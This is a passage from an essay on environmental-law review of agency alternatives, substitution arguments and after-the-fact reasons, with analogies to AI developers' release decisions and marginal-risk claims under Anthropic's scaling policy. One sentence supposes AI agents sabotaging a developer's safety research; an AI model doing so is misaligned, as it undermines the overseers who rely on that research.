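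A long, varied list of alternatives can also favor one outcome. The Ninth Circuit's *California v. Block* (1982) concerned a Forest Service plan for 62 million acres of roadless national forest. The agency sorted the land into three categories: Wilderness, which it would recommend to Congress for permanent protection; Further Planning; and Nonwilderness. Its draft EIS considered ten ways to divide the land among them. The final plan put 15 million acres into Wilderness, 10.8 million into Further Planning and 36 million into Nonwilderness.

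According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *California v. Bergland*, the trial judge found that the study favoured developing the forests' resources. The appeals court agreed that the study's ten options covered too narrow a range. The agency had included extreme options, such as making all the land Wilderness, only as points of reference. None of the options it seriously considered put more than a third of the acreage into Wilderness, which left out most of the range in which preservation would have come first. The agency also had not considered whether already developed areas could supply more timber and minerals, which might have eased the conflict between development and preservation.

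The Forest Service answered that it would study individual sites later, before anyone developed them. The court rejected this argument because the agency's own rules required it to manage Nonwilderness land for other uses for the next ten to fifteen years, so preservation would no longer be an option by the time of the later study. The agency had also reduced each area's wilderness qualities to a single score between 4 and 28. A reader could not tell from that score which features of an area a given option would destroy.

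### The missing middle option

Buckeye Wind planned a wind farm in Champaign County, Ohio, near summer colonies of the endangered Indiana bat. It needed a permit from the US Fish and Wildlife Service for the bats that its turbines would harm or kill. Much depended on the "cut-in speed", the wind speed at which the blades begin to turn and generate power, because a higher cut-in speed may kill fewer bats. Collier (2017), in *Union Neighbors United, Inc. v. Jewell*, sets out the choices, which run here from the most protective to the least:

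| Option | Operation at night | Bats harmed or killed per year | Could the project still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | No wind farm | None | No project |
| "Max Alternative" | Turbines off whenever bats are active | None | No |
| Union Neighbors' suggestion, which the agency did not study | Cut-in speed of 6.5 metres per second | Fewer than under Buckeye's plan | Yes, according to the group |
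| Buckeye's plan | Cut-in speed of up to 6.0 metres per second, April to October | About 5.2 | Yes |
| "Minimal Alternative" | Cut-in speed of 5.0 metres per second, early evenings, August to October | About 12 | Yes |

Without the third row, Buckeye's plan looks like a sensible compromise. Every remaining option that protects bats better either prevents the wind farm or makes it uneconomic, and the only other workable option kills more than twice as many bats.

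Union Neighbors, a group of local residents, had repeatedly asked the agency to consider a higher cut-in speed. The agency replied that the Max Alternative was enough. It argued in court that losing 5.2 bats a year would have an insignificant effect on the population, so Buckeye's plan hardly differed from a plan that killed none. It also pointed out that anyone could create endless alternatives by varying speeds, seasons and habitats.

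In 2016 the D.C. Circuit required the agency to consider at least one realistic option that would harm materially fewer bats and still allow the project to go ahead. The agency did not have to study endless variations, or even the residents' proposal. The court relied on the agency's statement of purpose, which included protecting the Indiana bat. Five years earlier, the same court had upheld a narrower range of alternatives for a natural gas project, where the Bureau of Land Management had described its purpose only as acting on the company's proposal.

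The Fish and Wildlife Service lost partly because it had named the bat's protection as a goal. This gives agencies an awkward incentive to promise only to respond to an application, which leaves opponents less to use against them. Collier sees the ruling as a departure from the usual deference and suggests that the strict law on endangered species may have influenced it. In Westlands, a 2004 water case, the Ninth Circuit had refused to require more mid-range alternatives.

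### Dropping an option early

No agency can study every idea in depth, and judges let agencies drop some after a brief explanation. Swartz's *Recent NEPA Cases (2004)* cites Lee v. U.S. Air Force, in which an appeals court approved a screening process because the selection standards were reasonable. In another case, highway officials planning a new bridge across the Potomac near Washington excluded designs with only ten lanes. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* defended that decision, arguing that ten lanes would not adequately relieve congestion or improve safety.

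A short reason can be enough if a reader can check it. For example, a reader can use traffic forecasts to check whether a bridge needs more than ten lanes. In the Marion case, the claim that two water projects would cost more than one was just as short, but no figures supported it. Even a reason that can be checked does not justify rejecting an alternative if the project's purpose was badly defined. If the BLM rejects a landfill site because it contains none of Kaiser's mine waste, the reason is specific, true and easy to verify, but the BLM should not have made mine waste a criterion.

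Opponents who want an agency to examine an alternative must explain it well enough for officials to see why it deserves attention. The Supreme Court applied this rule in Vermont Yankee (1978), where the complaint was that regulators had not properly examined energy conservation as an alternative to two nuclear reactors in Michigan. Energy conservation was still a new and ill-defined idea when the regulators were considering the reactors. The Court held that a study isn't defective merely because it fails to include "every alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man".

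The Court applied a similar rule in Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen (2004). The department had written safety rules for Mexican trucks entering the United States, and environmental groups and trucking unions complained that it should have considered other rules that might reduce pollution. None had proposed any during the agency's study, so the Court held that they had forfeited the objection. It added that some flaws might be so obvious that challengers could raise them in court without having pointed them out to the agency.

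As Swartz notes, the rule presumes that the public had a chance to comment. It becomes harsher when agencies no longer have to publish a draft, since opponents may need to name the missing option before they have seen the agency's list. It also favours those who can afford engineers, because judges can recognise a missing alternative much more easily when someone has described it concretely. The landowners in Marion could point to a pipeline, and the residents in Ohio to a specific speed in metres per second.

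### Deference before and after Seven County

Most challenges fail. Smith's *A review of recent NEPA alternatives analysis case law* (2007) found that agencies won 30 of 37 federal appeals court decisions on alternatives from 1996 to 2005. Opponents most often complained that the agency had left out reasonable options, and next most often that it had defined the purpose and need improperly. The Marion and Huckleberry Mountain cases fall within those years and are exceptions.

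Smith saw little support in the figures for rewriting the law to clarify the duty, but Congress did so in 2023. The results are weaker evidence of whether officials considered the alternatives sincerely, because a judge who upholds a list of alternatives has found only that it is reasonable under a lenient standard. The officials who wrote it may still have made up their minds beforehand.

The Supreme Court made the standard more lenient on 29 May 2025, when it decided Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit had faulted the Surface Transportation Board for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage, so the dispute was about effects rather than alternatives. All eight justices who took part sided with the Board.

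Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion covers more than drilling and refining. He wrote that courts should not interfere with an agency's judgements about how widely and deeply to study a project, expressly including its assessment of feasible alternatives, as long as those judgements fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". He added that a defect in an EIS does not necessarily justify cancelling the approval, at least without reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study.

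That last point could matter most to opponents. In the Marion case, the Seventh Circuit cancelled the permit even though it thought the Corps was probably right. A court that thought the Corps was probably right today would struggle to justify cancelling the permit.

The older decisions have also lost some of their legal basis. The Seventh Circuit, and the D.C. Circuit in the bat case, relied on a Council on Environmental Quality regulation that required agencies to consider "all reasonable alternatives". That regulation is gone, so agencies need to cover only the statute's "reasonable range".

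Appeals courts still review alternatives, however. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit decided American Whitewater v. U.S. Forest Service, a case about plans to cut down trees burned in wildfires. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the court asked whether the statement of purpose and need was reasonable, and then whether the range of alternatives was reasonable in light of it. Those are essentially the first two questions from the Marion case. The court let the Forest Service prioritize safety even if that narrowed the range, and accepted an analysis with only two detailed alternatives.

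This ruling is weak evidence of a change. The opponents had conceded that the purpose was not unreasonably narrow, the document was an environmental assessment rather than a full EIS, and the Ninth Circuit had accepted two alternatives in the Oregon forest case 13 years earlier. The decision was also an unpublished memorandum, which does not bind later panels.

An earlier ruling shows that agencies can still lose. In June 2025, two weeks after Seven County, the Ninth Circuit reviewed the BLM's approval of Willow, a large oil project in Alaska. The BLM had excluded some options because they would leave too much recoverable oil in the ground. It then approved a reduced version of the project without explaining whether that version met the same standard. The court found this arbitrary and sent the decision back for an explanation, but it left the approval in place, so the opponents didn't stop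 the project.

### What judges can still test

Several questions survive, some more securely than others.

- Could anything except the proposal achieve the stated purpose? Burlington itself prohibits a purpose that only one option can meet. The question matters more since 2023, because an option that fails the purpose no longer has to appear at all.
- Did the agency check the sponsor's claim that nothing else would work? Judges will accept a modest check, such as a cost estimate, but a bare assertion remains risky.
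- Do the options differ in the harm that people are worried about? Two versions of a land exchange that expose the same forest to logging do not, whatever their acreages.
- Is there a workable option that does less harm than the proposal? Seven County probably weakens this test most, since deciding how many points to study along a scale is the kind of judgement the Supreme Court left to agencies.
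- Did the agency hold its own plan to the standard that it used to exclude the others? Willow suggests that this test remains strong, perhaps because a judge can apply it without second-guessing the agency's expertise.

An AI developer could exclude rival release options in the same way, by writing that the purpose of its decision is "general release this quarter". That purpose would rule out three months of access for vetted users, because it is not general, and a delay for more testing, because it would run into the next quarter. General access with the model's most dangerous abilities blocked might survive, unless the company added that customers must receive the full model. The only choices left would then be launches on different days this quarter and no release, which fails the purpose by definition. Each rejection would be accurate given the stated purpose. Because the company would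 be both sponsor and decision-maker, no separate official would question why the release had to be general or happen this quarter.

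## Does it count that someone else would do it anyway?

An agency can list good alternatives and still misrepresent their effects. The no-action alternative is the easiest to distort because its effects depend on what others would do if the agency refused the project. If the agency predicts that another company would do the same thing, refusal seems to achieve nothing, and the project's harms no longer count against approving it.

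Suppose a company wants to open a coal mine. Mining and burning its coal would release 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Getting the same amount of coal from other, dirtier mines would release 105 million tonnes. The effect of approving the new mine on emissions depends on how much of that coal the other mines would supply if the new one never opened.

| Share of the coal that other mines would supply | Emissions if the agency refuses | Effect of approving the mine |
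|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 million tonnes more |
| Half | 52.5 million tonnes | 47.5 million tonnes more |
| 90% | 94.5 million tonnes | 5.5 million tonnes more |
| All | 105 million tonnes | 5 million tonnes less |

The break-even replacement share is about 95%. If an agency assumes full replacement when the true share is 90%, it is wrong by only ten percentage points, but it will conclude that the mine would reduce emissions when it would increase them.

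Full replacement, which judges call "perfect substitution", is unlikely in most markets. When a large mine stays shut, coal becomes scarcer and its price tends to rise, so some buyers switch to another fuel or use less.

### Coal in Wyoming

When the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) decided to offer four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, it assumed perfect substitution, meaning that other mines would fill the gap if it refused the leases. The leases would prolong the life of two mines that together produced 230 million tons a year, about 19.7% of American coal. Burning that coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equivalent to roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. The BLM nevertheless concluded that refusing the leases would not appreciably change national emissions.

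Two environmental groups sued. One had challenged the assumption in its comments on the draft EIS without offering any facts against it, but the groups still won. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, Judge Briscoe (2017) held for the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the BLM had no evidence for its assumption. The agency had not examined how fast other mines could produce coal or how much more their coal would cost.

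The court also found the assumption irrational. The BLM expected the replacement coal to be more expensive, yet it assumed that power companies would burn just as much. A government forecast that the BLM had used elsewhere in its analysis included a scenario in which coal cost 52% more in 2030 and the country burned 16% less of it. Even if other mines had replaced 95% of the coal with coal that was no dirtier, refusing the leases would have prevented about 19 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

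Courts sometimes accept an assumption this absolute. In Baltimore Gas (1983), the Supreme Court let nuclear regulators assume that permanent waste stores would work perfectly. Briscoe considered that case different because the nuclear assumption had played a limited part in the analysis, the regulators had overstated the harm overall, and the question lay at the frontiers of science. But the coal assumption was central to the choice between leasing and not leasing, and it made leasing look better.

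The court ordered the BLM to revise its EIS and its decisions but left the leases in force. Mining had already begun under three of them. The court did not require the BLM to use any particular economic model. The BLM could still conclude that other mines would replace most of the coal if it had data to support that.

### Oil in Alaska

Three years later, the Ninth Circuit reviewed an estimate from an economic model. Hilcorp, an energy company, wanted to extract about 120 million barrels of oil from a site called Liberty, off the north coast of Alaska. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) estimated that drilling would lead to 64.57 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, and not drilling to 89.94 million. By that estimate, leaving the oil in the ground would add about 25 million tonnes, because the replacement oil would travel further and come from places with weaker environmental rules.

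In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), Judge Paez rejected the opponents' first objection, that BOEM had used the market model only for the no-action alternative. An agency can add the replacement oil's emissions to the no-action alternative or subtract them from the project, and the difference between the two alternatives will be the same. In the mine example, full replacement gives either 100 for the project and 105 for no action, or minus 5 for the project and zero for no action.

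Their second objection succeeded. In the model, foreign oil consumption was the same whether or not Hilcorp drilled. But more oil from Alaska would lower the world price slightly, so people abroad would burn more. BOEM answered that Liberty was too small a part of the world market for this to matter.

The effect should be compared with Liberty's own output, not with the world oil market. Over 15 to 20 years, Liberty would produce roughly 20,000 barrels a day. Suppose half of this added to consumption abroad and the other half replaced oil from elsewhere. The extra 10,000 barrels a day would be only about 0.01% of the roughly 100 million barrels the world uses each day, but it would be half of Liberty's output.

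The court found that BOEM had cited no evidence for its answer, while the opponents had supplied studies showing how to make the estimate. One study estimated that emissions from the Keystone XL pipeline would be four times what a model that ignored the world oil market had predicted. The court cancelled the project's approval and required BOEM either to estimate the emissions from foreign consumption or to explain specifically why it could not, summarizing the existing research. Paez gave BOEM little deference because the economics of greenhouse gases lay outside its expertise. Judges may be slower to limit deference in this way since Seven County.

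### Coal in Cumbria

The same argument failed in England, under different legislation. In December 2022 a government minister allowed West Cumbria Mining to open a mine at Whitehaven and dig about 60 million tonnes of coking coal, which is used to make steel, by 2049. The company expected the mine's own operations to release 1.85 million tonnes of greenhouse gases after mitigation. It promised to offset these and called the project a "net zero mine". Burning the coal would release about 220 million tonnes. The company argued that burning it would not add to the world's emissions, because its coal would replace American coal in British and European steelworks.

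Michael Grubb, an expert witness for the opponents, calculated how sensitive that claim was to the replacement rate. If 99% of the Whitehaven coal replaced American coal, the other 1% would still release 2.2 million tonnes, more than the mine's own operations. At 90% replacement, the figure would be 22 million. The company later produced a calculation that credited the project with a cleaner mine and shorter journeys. Even on those figures, the project needed about 92% replacement to avoid a net increase in emissions, so about 55 million tonnes of American coal would have to stay in the ground.

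Mr Justice Holgate (2024), in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others*, pointed out that the company had to prove both that its coal would displace an almost equal amount of American coal from Europe and that nobody else would want the displaced coal. But the company's own consultants expected Asian demand for that type of American coal to grow, and the minister had not dealt with this. The judge could not reconcile the minister's finding of only "a significant degree of substitution" with his conclusion that total emissions would barely change "regardless of whether there is perfect substitution or not".

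Holgate ruled that the court had to quash the permission, as the government had by then accepted on a related ground. The company should have assessed both the emissions from burning its coal and the extent of any substitution, early enough for the public to respond. He also insisted on keeping the emissions separate from the substitution. Even if American coal left in the ground offset the emissions from Whitehaven coal, those emissions would still be an effect of the mine.

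An argument that something would happen anyway can succeed when the evidence is strong. The judge contrasted Whitehaven with an Irish dispute over a cheese factory that would use 450 million litres of milk a year. The planning authority had found that the milk would come from existing sources and that farmers would produce it with or without the factory. That finding was about existing milk production, whereas the Whitehaven claim was a forecast about American mines over 25 years.

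The opponents also argued that approving the mine would influence other governments. John Ashton, a former British climate diplomat, testified that Britain had used its own retreat from coal to persuade other countries to follow, and that a new mine would seriously damage its ability to do so. Holgate did not decide whether Ashton was right, but he held that the minister had failed to answer the point lawfully, partly because the minister's reply relied on the flawed claim that the mine would be net zero. Substitution arguments usually treat other people's conduct as fixed, but Ashton's evidence suggested that their conduct depended partly on the decision.

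### Releasing a model that rivals could match

AI developers make a similar argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models already impose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes it as arguing that the company's systems pose relatively less risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes, as perfect substitution does, that nothing the company does will reduce them.

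The policy puts conditions on this argument. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose "significant risks in absolute terms", even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi sums up the excuse this clause guards against as "you should see the other guy". Like the Whitehaven ruling, the clause separates the harm from whatever might offset it.

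If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also report what it knows about how its models' capabilities and safeguards "compare to those of relevant competitors", now and in the future. It must explain how the comparison affected its risk assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

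The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the policy also requires "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the board). This wording comes from Version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026. The policy has been revised three times since then, and Anthropic's August Risk Report lists changes to governance and review, so the approval step may have changed.

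These conditions require more than the BLM's unsupported assertion about coal, but they leave gaps. Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high, and if it decides that the risk is low, it doesn't have to analyse its competitors. The required comparison can show that a rival's model could give an attacker the same help, much as West Cumbria Mining argued that its coal was good enough to replace American coal. But it doesn't show what the rival would do if Anthropic held back.

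The argument is strongest when an equally capable model is already available to everyone. In the earlier example, three months of vetted access reduced the risk from eight to one in a hundred million per year. If the people turned away could use a rival's model, and this restored 90% of the avoided risk, the restriction would reduce the risk by 0.7 in a hundred million per year instead of seven. If the rival's safeguards were weaker, the restriction could even increase the risk, just as refusing the cleaner mine increased emissions under full replacement. Anthropic adds that, in the longer term, responsible developers who pause while others continue "would lose their ability to do safety research".

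AI models are also easier to replace than coal. Coal companies have to mine more coal for each extra customer, but an AI company with enough computing power can serve more users with the same model, and anyone can copy a model whose parameters are public.

But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and any one of them would give attackers all the help they need. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, because withdrawing its model alone would leave the risk unchanged. The three reports add up to zero, even though the risk would disappear if all three companies withdrew their models.

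A release may also change what rivals do. It can show them that a capability is achievable and that customers will pay for it, and it may push a hesitant company to launch its own model sooner. Anthropic's policy relies on this kind of influence, since the company hopes to spread stricter safety standards partly through "example-setting". It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and could be adopted at similar cost. A company that expects rivals to adopt its safety practices also has to consider whether its releases will prompt them to release similar models.

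The marginal-risk argument is a weaker excuse for dangers that arise inside a company. If a developer deploys AI agents on its own systems and they sabotage its safety research, a rival's model would not have caused that damage anyway. Keeping the agents out might reduce the developer's lead, but it would remove that risk.

### How soon would a substitute arrive?

The main question with coal is what share of it other mines would replace, while with the misuse of an AI model it is often when somebody else will offer an equivalent. Misusers have no substitute until then, but afterwards they may be able to replace the model almost completely.

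Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall it or control how people use it. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

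On either figure, a leading developer could restrict a new model for three months before an open-weight equivalent appeared. If the restriction lasted six months, a substitute would be available for the second half by Raschka's general measure, but only at about the end by Epoch AI's. A developer that used the general figure to justify releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills would therefore understate what waiting could achieve.

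Both figures are incomplete estimates. A closed rival might match the model sooner, and the developer would then need to know how much dangerous help a determined user could get from it despite its safeguards. The gaps also arose while the leading companies were releasing their models. If open-weight developers learn from those releases, holding a model back would also delay the substitute.

Past decisions to hold a model back, such as Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, could show whether another developer releases a similar model instead. Researchers could find out when a model with comparable hacking skills first became generally available, and whether its developer changed its plans because of Anthropic's decision. A single case would not give a reliable rate of substitution, but a developer with only a rough range could still work out how much substitution its argument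 needs, as Grubb did for Whitehaven.

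## How do courts stop reasons from being written after the decision?

In the Wyoming coal case, the Bureau of Land Management had to go back and look for evidence for its claim that other mines would make up the lost production. If it found some, it could write a convincing analysis, but the analysis would explain a choice officials had made years earlier without that evidence.

American courts have three ways of dealing with reasons written after the decision. They judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave when it made it, require the agency to finish its environmental analysis before committing itself, and, very occasionally, refuse to believe the agency's stated reason. The rule about commitment comes from NEPA, and the other two come from general administrative law. Opponents sue under the Administrative Procedure Act because NEPA has no provision for lawsuits, as Hart (2022) explains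 in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*. Judges then apply rules they developed in disputes about company shares, immigration and the census.

### Holding the agency to its first explanation

In the leading case, a utility holding company needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganise. While the SEC was considering its plans, the company's officers and directors bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, those shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the buyers had paid a fair price. It still made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest, saying that established court decisions forbade managers to profit in this way.

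In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the earlier court decisions the SEC had relied on did not support its order. The SEC had by then a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that its own long experience justified a strict rule. Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that the SEC might have adopted a rule on that basis, but it had not. The Court had to judge the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

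Courts apply a stricter rule to agencies than to trial judges. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong legal reason, an appeals court can supply the right one. Frankfurter explained that an agency's decision may depend on a policy judgement that only the agency has the authority to make. If a court accepts a substitute reason from the agency's lawyers, it upholds a judgement that nobody with authority made. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that courts also uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and argues that something more than distrust of agency lawyers must explain the stricter rule for agencies.

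Justice Thurgood Marshall (1971), in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, applied the rule to a decision that came with no explanation. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane motorway through a 342-acre park in Memphis, under a statute that protected parkland more strictly than NEPA does. He never said why the road could not go around the park or under it. When local residents and conservation groups sued, the government produced affidavits, written for the lawsuit, stating that the Secretary had made the decision himself and that the facts supported it. Two lower courts relied on them. Marshall dismissed them as "post hoc" rationalisations and ordered the trial judge to review the full record that the Secretary had when he made the decision.

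The record might not show the Secretary's reasons either, so Marshall allowed the trial judge to question the officials who took part. Courts normally avoid such questioning. If an agency made findings at the time of its decision, its opponents must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before they can question anyone. The Secretary had made no findings, so he did not have that protection. Officials who write down their reasons promptly are therefore much less likely to have to testify about them, so even a cynical official has a motive to write them down.

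Marshall did not ban late explanations altogether. The Secretary could still prepare findings, although the trial judge would have to view them "critically".

### How much can an agency add later?

The Supreme Court set a clearer limit in a case about Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). From 2012, this programme let people who had come to the United States illegally as children apply for two years' protection from deportation, along with work permits and some benefits. About 700,000 people used it. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, ended the programme because the Attorney General had concluded that it was unlawful. A trial judge found her explanation inadequate and gave the Department a chance to expand it. Nine months after Duke's decision, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, kept the decision in place and offered three reasons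 for it.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court said that an agency in this position can either elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision. A new decision can rest on new reasons, but the agency must follow all the procedures it requires. Nielsen chose to elaborate, so she could not add new reasons.

Nielsen's first reason, that DACA was illegal, was the same as Duke's. Her second was that the programme was at least legally doubtful and would lead to burdensome litigation. Chief Justice John Roberts treated the second reason as new, because an agency can choose to keep a legally doubtful programme but presumably has to act on an illegal one. Her third was a set of policy reasons, such as a preference for leaving the matter to Congress, none of which appeared in Duke's memorandum. The Court refused to consider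 the second and third reasons.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting on this point, thought the rule was meant to stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court. Nielsen was the official in charge of the policy, not a lawyer defending someone else's decision, and he saw little sense in ignoring her explanation and then asking her department for another. Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". If agencies can keep adding reasons, the public cannot respond to them in time and opponents have to contest a case that keeps changing. Three courts had already found flaws in Duke's explanation before Nielsen wrote hers. Eidelson (2020), who had co-written a brief for some of the challengers, also defended the Court's refusal in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*.

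Roberts's argument about public response has a weakness. Wolfman (2021), in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, notes that the government created DACA by memorandum, without inviting public comment. If the government could also have ended it by memorandum, a new decision by Nielsen would have given the public no more say than her explanation did. But it would have made her responsible for the decision as well as the reasons.

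Duke had also failed to consider ending the work permits and benefits while keeping the protection from deportation. The appeals court whose ruling she and the Attorney General relied on had objected to the permits and benefits, not to the protection. The Supreme Court said that an agency need not consider every alternative, but protection from deportation was the centrepiece of the existing policy, and her failure to consider keeping it was enough by itself to make her decision unlawful.

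The rule in these cases has a large gap. It stops an agency from adding reasons after it announces a decision, but not between making the decision and announcing it. An official can decide in January, spend five months looking for a defensible reason, and announce both in June without breaking the rule.

### Analysis before commitment

NEPA closes part of that gap by requiring the analysis to come early. One of the first major cases under the Act, Calvert Cliffs (1971), concerned nuclear plants that already had construction permits when NEPA took effect. According to the case digest *Major Cases Interpreting the National Environmental Policy Act*, the Atomic Energy Commission refused to consider ordering changes to these plants until construction had finished. The D.C. Circuit objected that changes might by then be "so costly as to be impossible", and preferred a delay while it could still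 do some good.

A signed agreement can commit an agency to a decision before its environmental review, just as starting construction can. The Makah, a tribe in Washington State, wanted to resume hunting gray whales and needed the US government to request a quota from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) agreed in writing to make the request. It finished its environmental assessment in October 1997 and found no significant effect.

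In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit held that NOAA's assessment came too late. If NOAA had found a significant effect, it might have had to break its agreement with the Makah tribe, so it had a strong reason not to find one. ICT's *Court of Appeals Suspends Makah Whaling* reports that the judges saw a possibility of bias in the tribe's favour. They did not need proof that anyone had written a dishonest assessment to order NOAA to suspend the agreement and start again.

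In Davis v. Mineta (2002), a case about a road project in the suburbs of Salt Lake City, the Tenth Circuit found that a consultant's contract had set the conclusion before anyone had done the analysis. The contract called for a finding of no significant impact by a certain date, not just an assessment of the project's effects.

Eight years later, in Forest Guardians v. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2010), the same court ruled for an agency accused of settling on a plan before it finished the environmental analysis. The agency wanted to release captive-bred aplomado falcons in New Mexico as an experimental population, a status that carries weaker legal protection. Opponents cited internal emails, among other evidence, to show that officials had already chosen the plan. The court held that predetermination requires an irreversible and irretrievable commitment to a plan that depends on the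 analysis coming out a certain way. The officials clearly favoured the plan but had not made such a commitment.

The Ninth Circuit had also referred to irreversible commitment in the whaling case, so the courts disagreed less about the test than their results suggest. NOAA had signed an agreement in the whaling case and the consultant in the Utah case had a contract, whereas the falcon case was mainly about what officials wanted.

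### Why an agency may have a favourite

An agency can lawfully announce which option it prefers before it has finished comparing them. NEPA practically presupposes a preference, because it applies to proposals, and somebody has to want a project before there is a proposal to study. The Council on Environmental Quality's former regulations required agencies to name their preferred alternative in the draft EIS, if they had one.

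When an agency names its preferred alternative, outsiders can focus on it and ask why a particular rival is worse. Banning preferences would probably lead officials to hide them rather than become neutral. Courts therefore ask whether the agency can still choose a different alternative, which depends on what it has signed, spent or promised.

That test misses pressures that make a change of plan unlikely without making the project legally irreversible. An agency may have spent $40 million on designs for one route, or its director may have privately promised the road to a senator. The test also gives officials a reason to prefer informal promises to contracts, since a contract gives a court written evidence of the commitment. Commitment is also a matter of degree, which the phrase "irreversible and irretrievable" obscures. NOAA could have broken its agreement with the Makah, though it would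 have lost some money and trust. The court still treated the agreement as a commitment, presumably because those losses were large enough to influence the people writing the assessment.

### A reason the Court refused to believe

In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask everyone whether they were citizens. He said he was acting at the request of the Department of Justice, which wanted better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law that protects minority voters. His memorandum compared four options:

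1. keep collecting citizenship data through a smaller annual survey, and improve the estimates by modelling;
2. put the question on the census;
3. use records that other agencies already held, which the Census Bureau recommended;
4. combine the census question with those records, which Ross chose.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld this comparison by five votes to four. The Census Bureau had warned that the question would discourage some non-citizens from responding, but the majority found its analysis inconclusive and thought Ross had weighed the risk reasonably. A different majority of five still ruled against him because it did not believe the reason he gave for wanting the data. Roberts was the only justice in both majorities.

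The evidence showed that Ross began working to add the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted it but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Department of Justice, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Department of Justice's civil rights staff showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce officials supplied much of the material for the letter requesting the question.

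After sending the letter, the Department of Justice declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data. If the department had really needed the data, it would presumably have wanted to hear about them. Roberts concluded that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived" and wrote that judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens.

Ross's memorandum shows that a good alternatives analysis doesn't prove that the reasons came before the decision. It listed real options, including the one his own experts preferred, and gave reasons for rejecting them that five justices found adequate. Ross also published his explanation at the time, which satisfied Chenery. But he had apparently made his decision before he found the purpose he gave for it.

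The Court limited its ruling. It said it is "hardly improper" for a new agency head to arrive with policy preferences and ask staff to find legal support for them. A court also cannot reject a stated reason merely because officials had other, unstated ones, such as politics. An agency that publishes a genuine reason is therefore probably safe, even if it keeps more embarrassing ones to itself. Ross lost because the only reason he gave appeared to have played no real part in his decision.

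Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, wrote that the Court had "for the first time ever" struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He thought the evidence was thin and feared that every controversial decision would now lead to accusations of bad faith and demands for internal documents. That danger is real, since opponents can allege pretext in almost any case. But few will have evidence like this, which came to light largely by accident.

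### What the record leaves out

The agency compiles the record that judges review, as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *In re Department of Commerce*, at an earlier stage of the census case. Judges presume that its staff chose the documents properly. Opponents who suspect that a document is missing have to give a judge grounds for thinking so, usually without having seen it.

In the census case, the government itself supplied the grounds. The record it first filed included the letter from the Department of Justice but not the long effort to obtain it. At the department's urging, Ross then filed a second memorandum disclosing that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the department would request it. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete, and the government eventually agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The trial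 judge found those pages enough on their own to prove pretext.

The judge had also ordered officials to give evidence outside the record. The Supreme Court held that the order came too early but let the results stand because the pages added to the record largely justified it. Without the second memorandum, the challengers might never have seen those pages.

Most agencies would have fought harder to keep them private. Under the deliberative-process privilege, agencies can usually withhold drafts, memoranda and emails in which staff debate what to do. The D.C. Circuit went further in Oceana v. Ross (2019), another case against the Commerce Department. It treated such documents as outside the administrative record, so an agency ordinarily need not even list the ones it has left out.

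The deliberative process privilege sensibly protects candor within an agency. A biologist who expects a court to quote her emails may stop putting doubts in writing, and then the agency's leaders will not hear them either. But the privilege also protects memoranda from people who argued for an alternative and lost, which are often the best evidence of whether officials took that alternative seriously. The public instead sees the agency's final account, written by the people who won the argument.

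### What happens when a decision goes back

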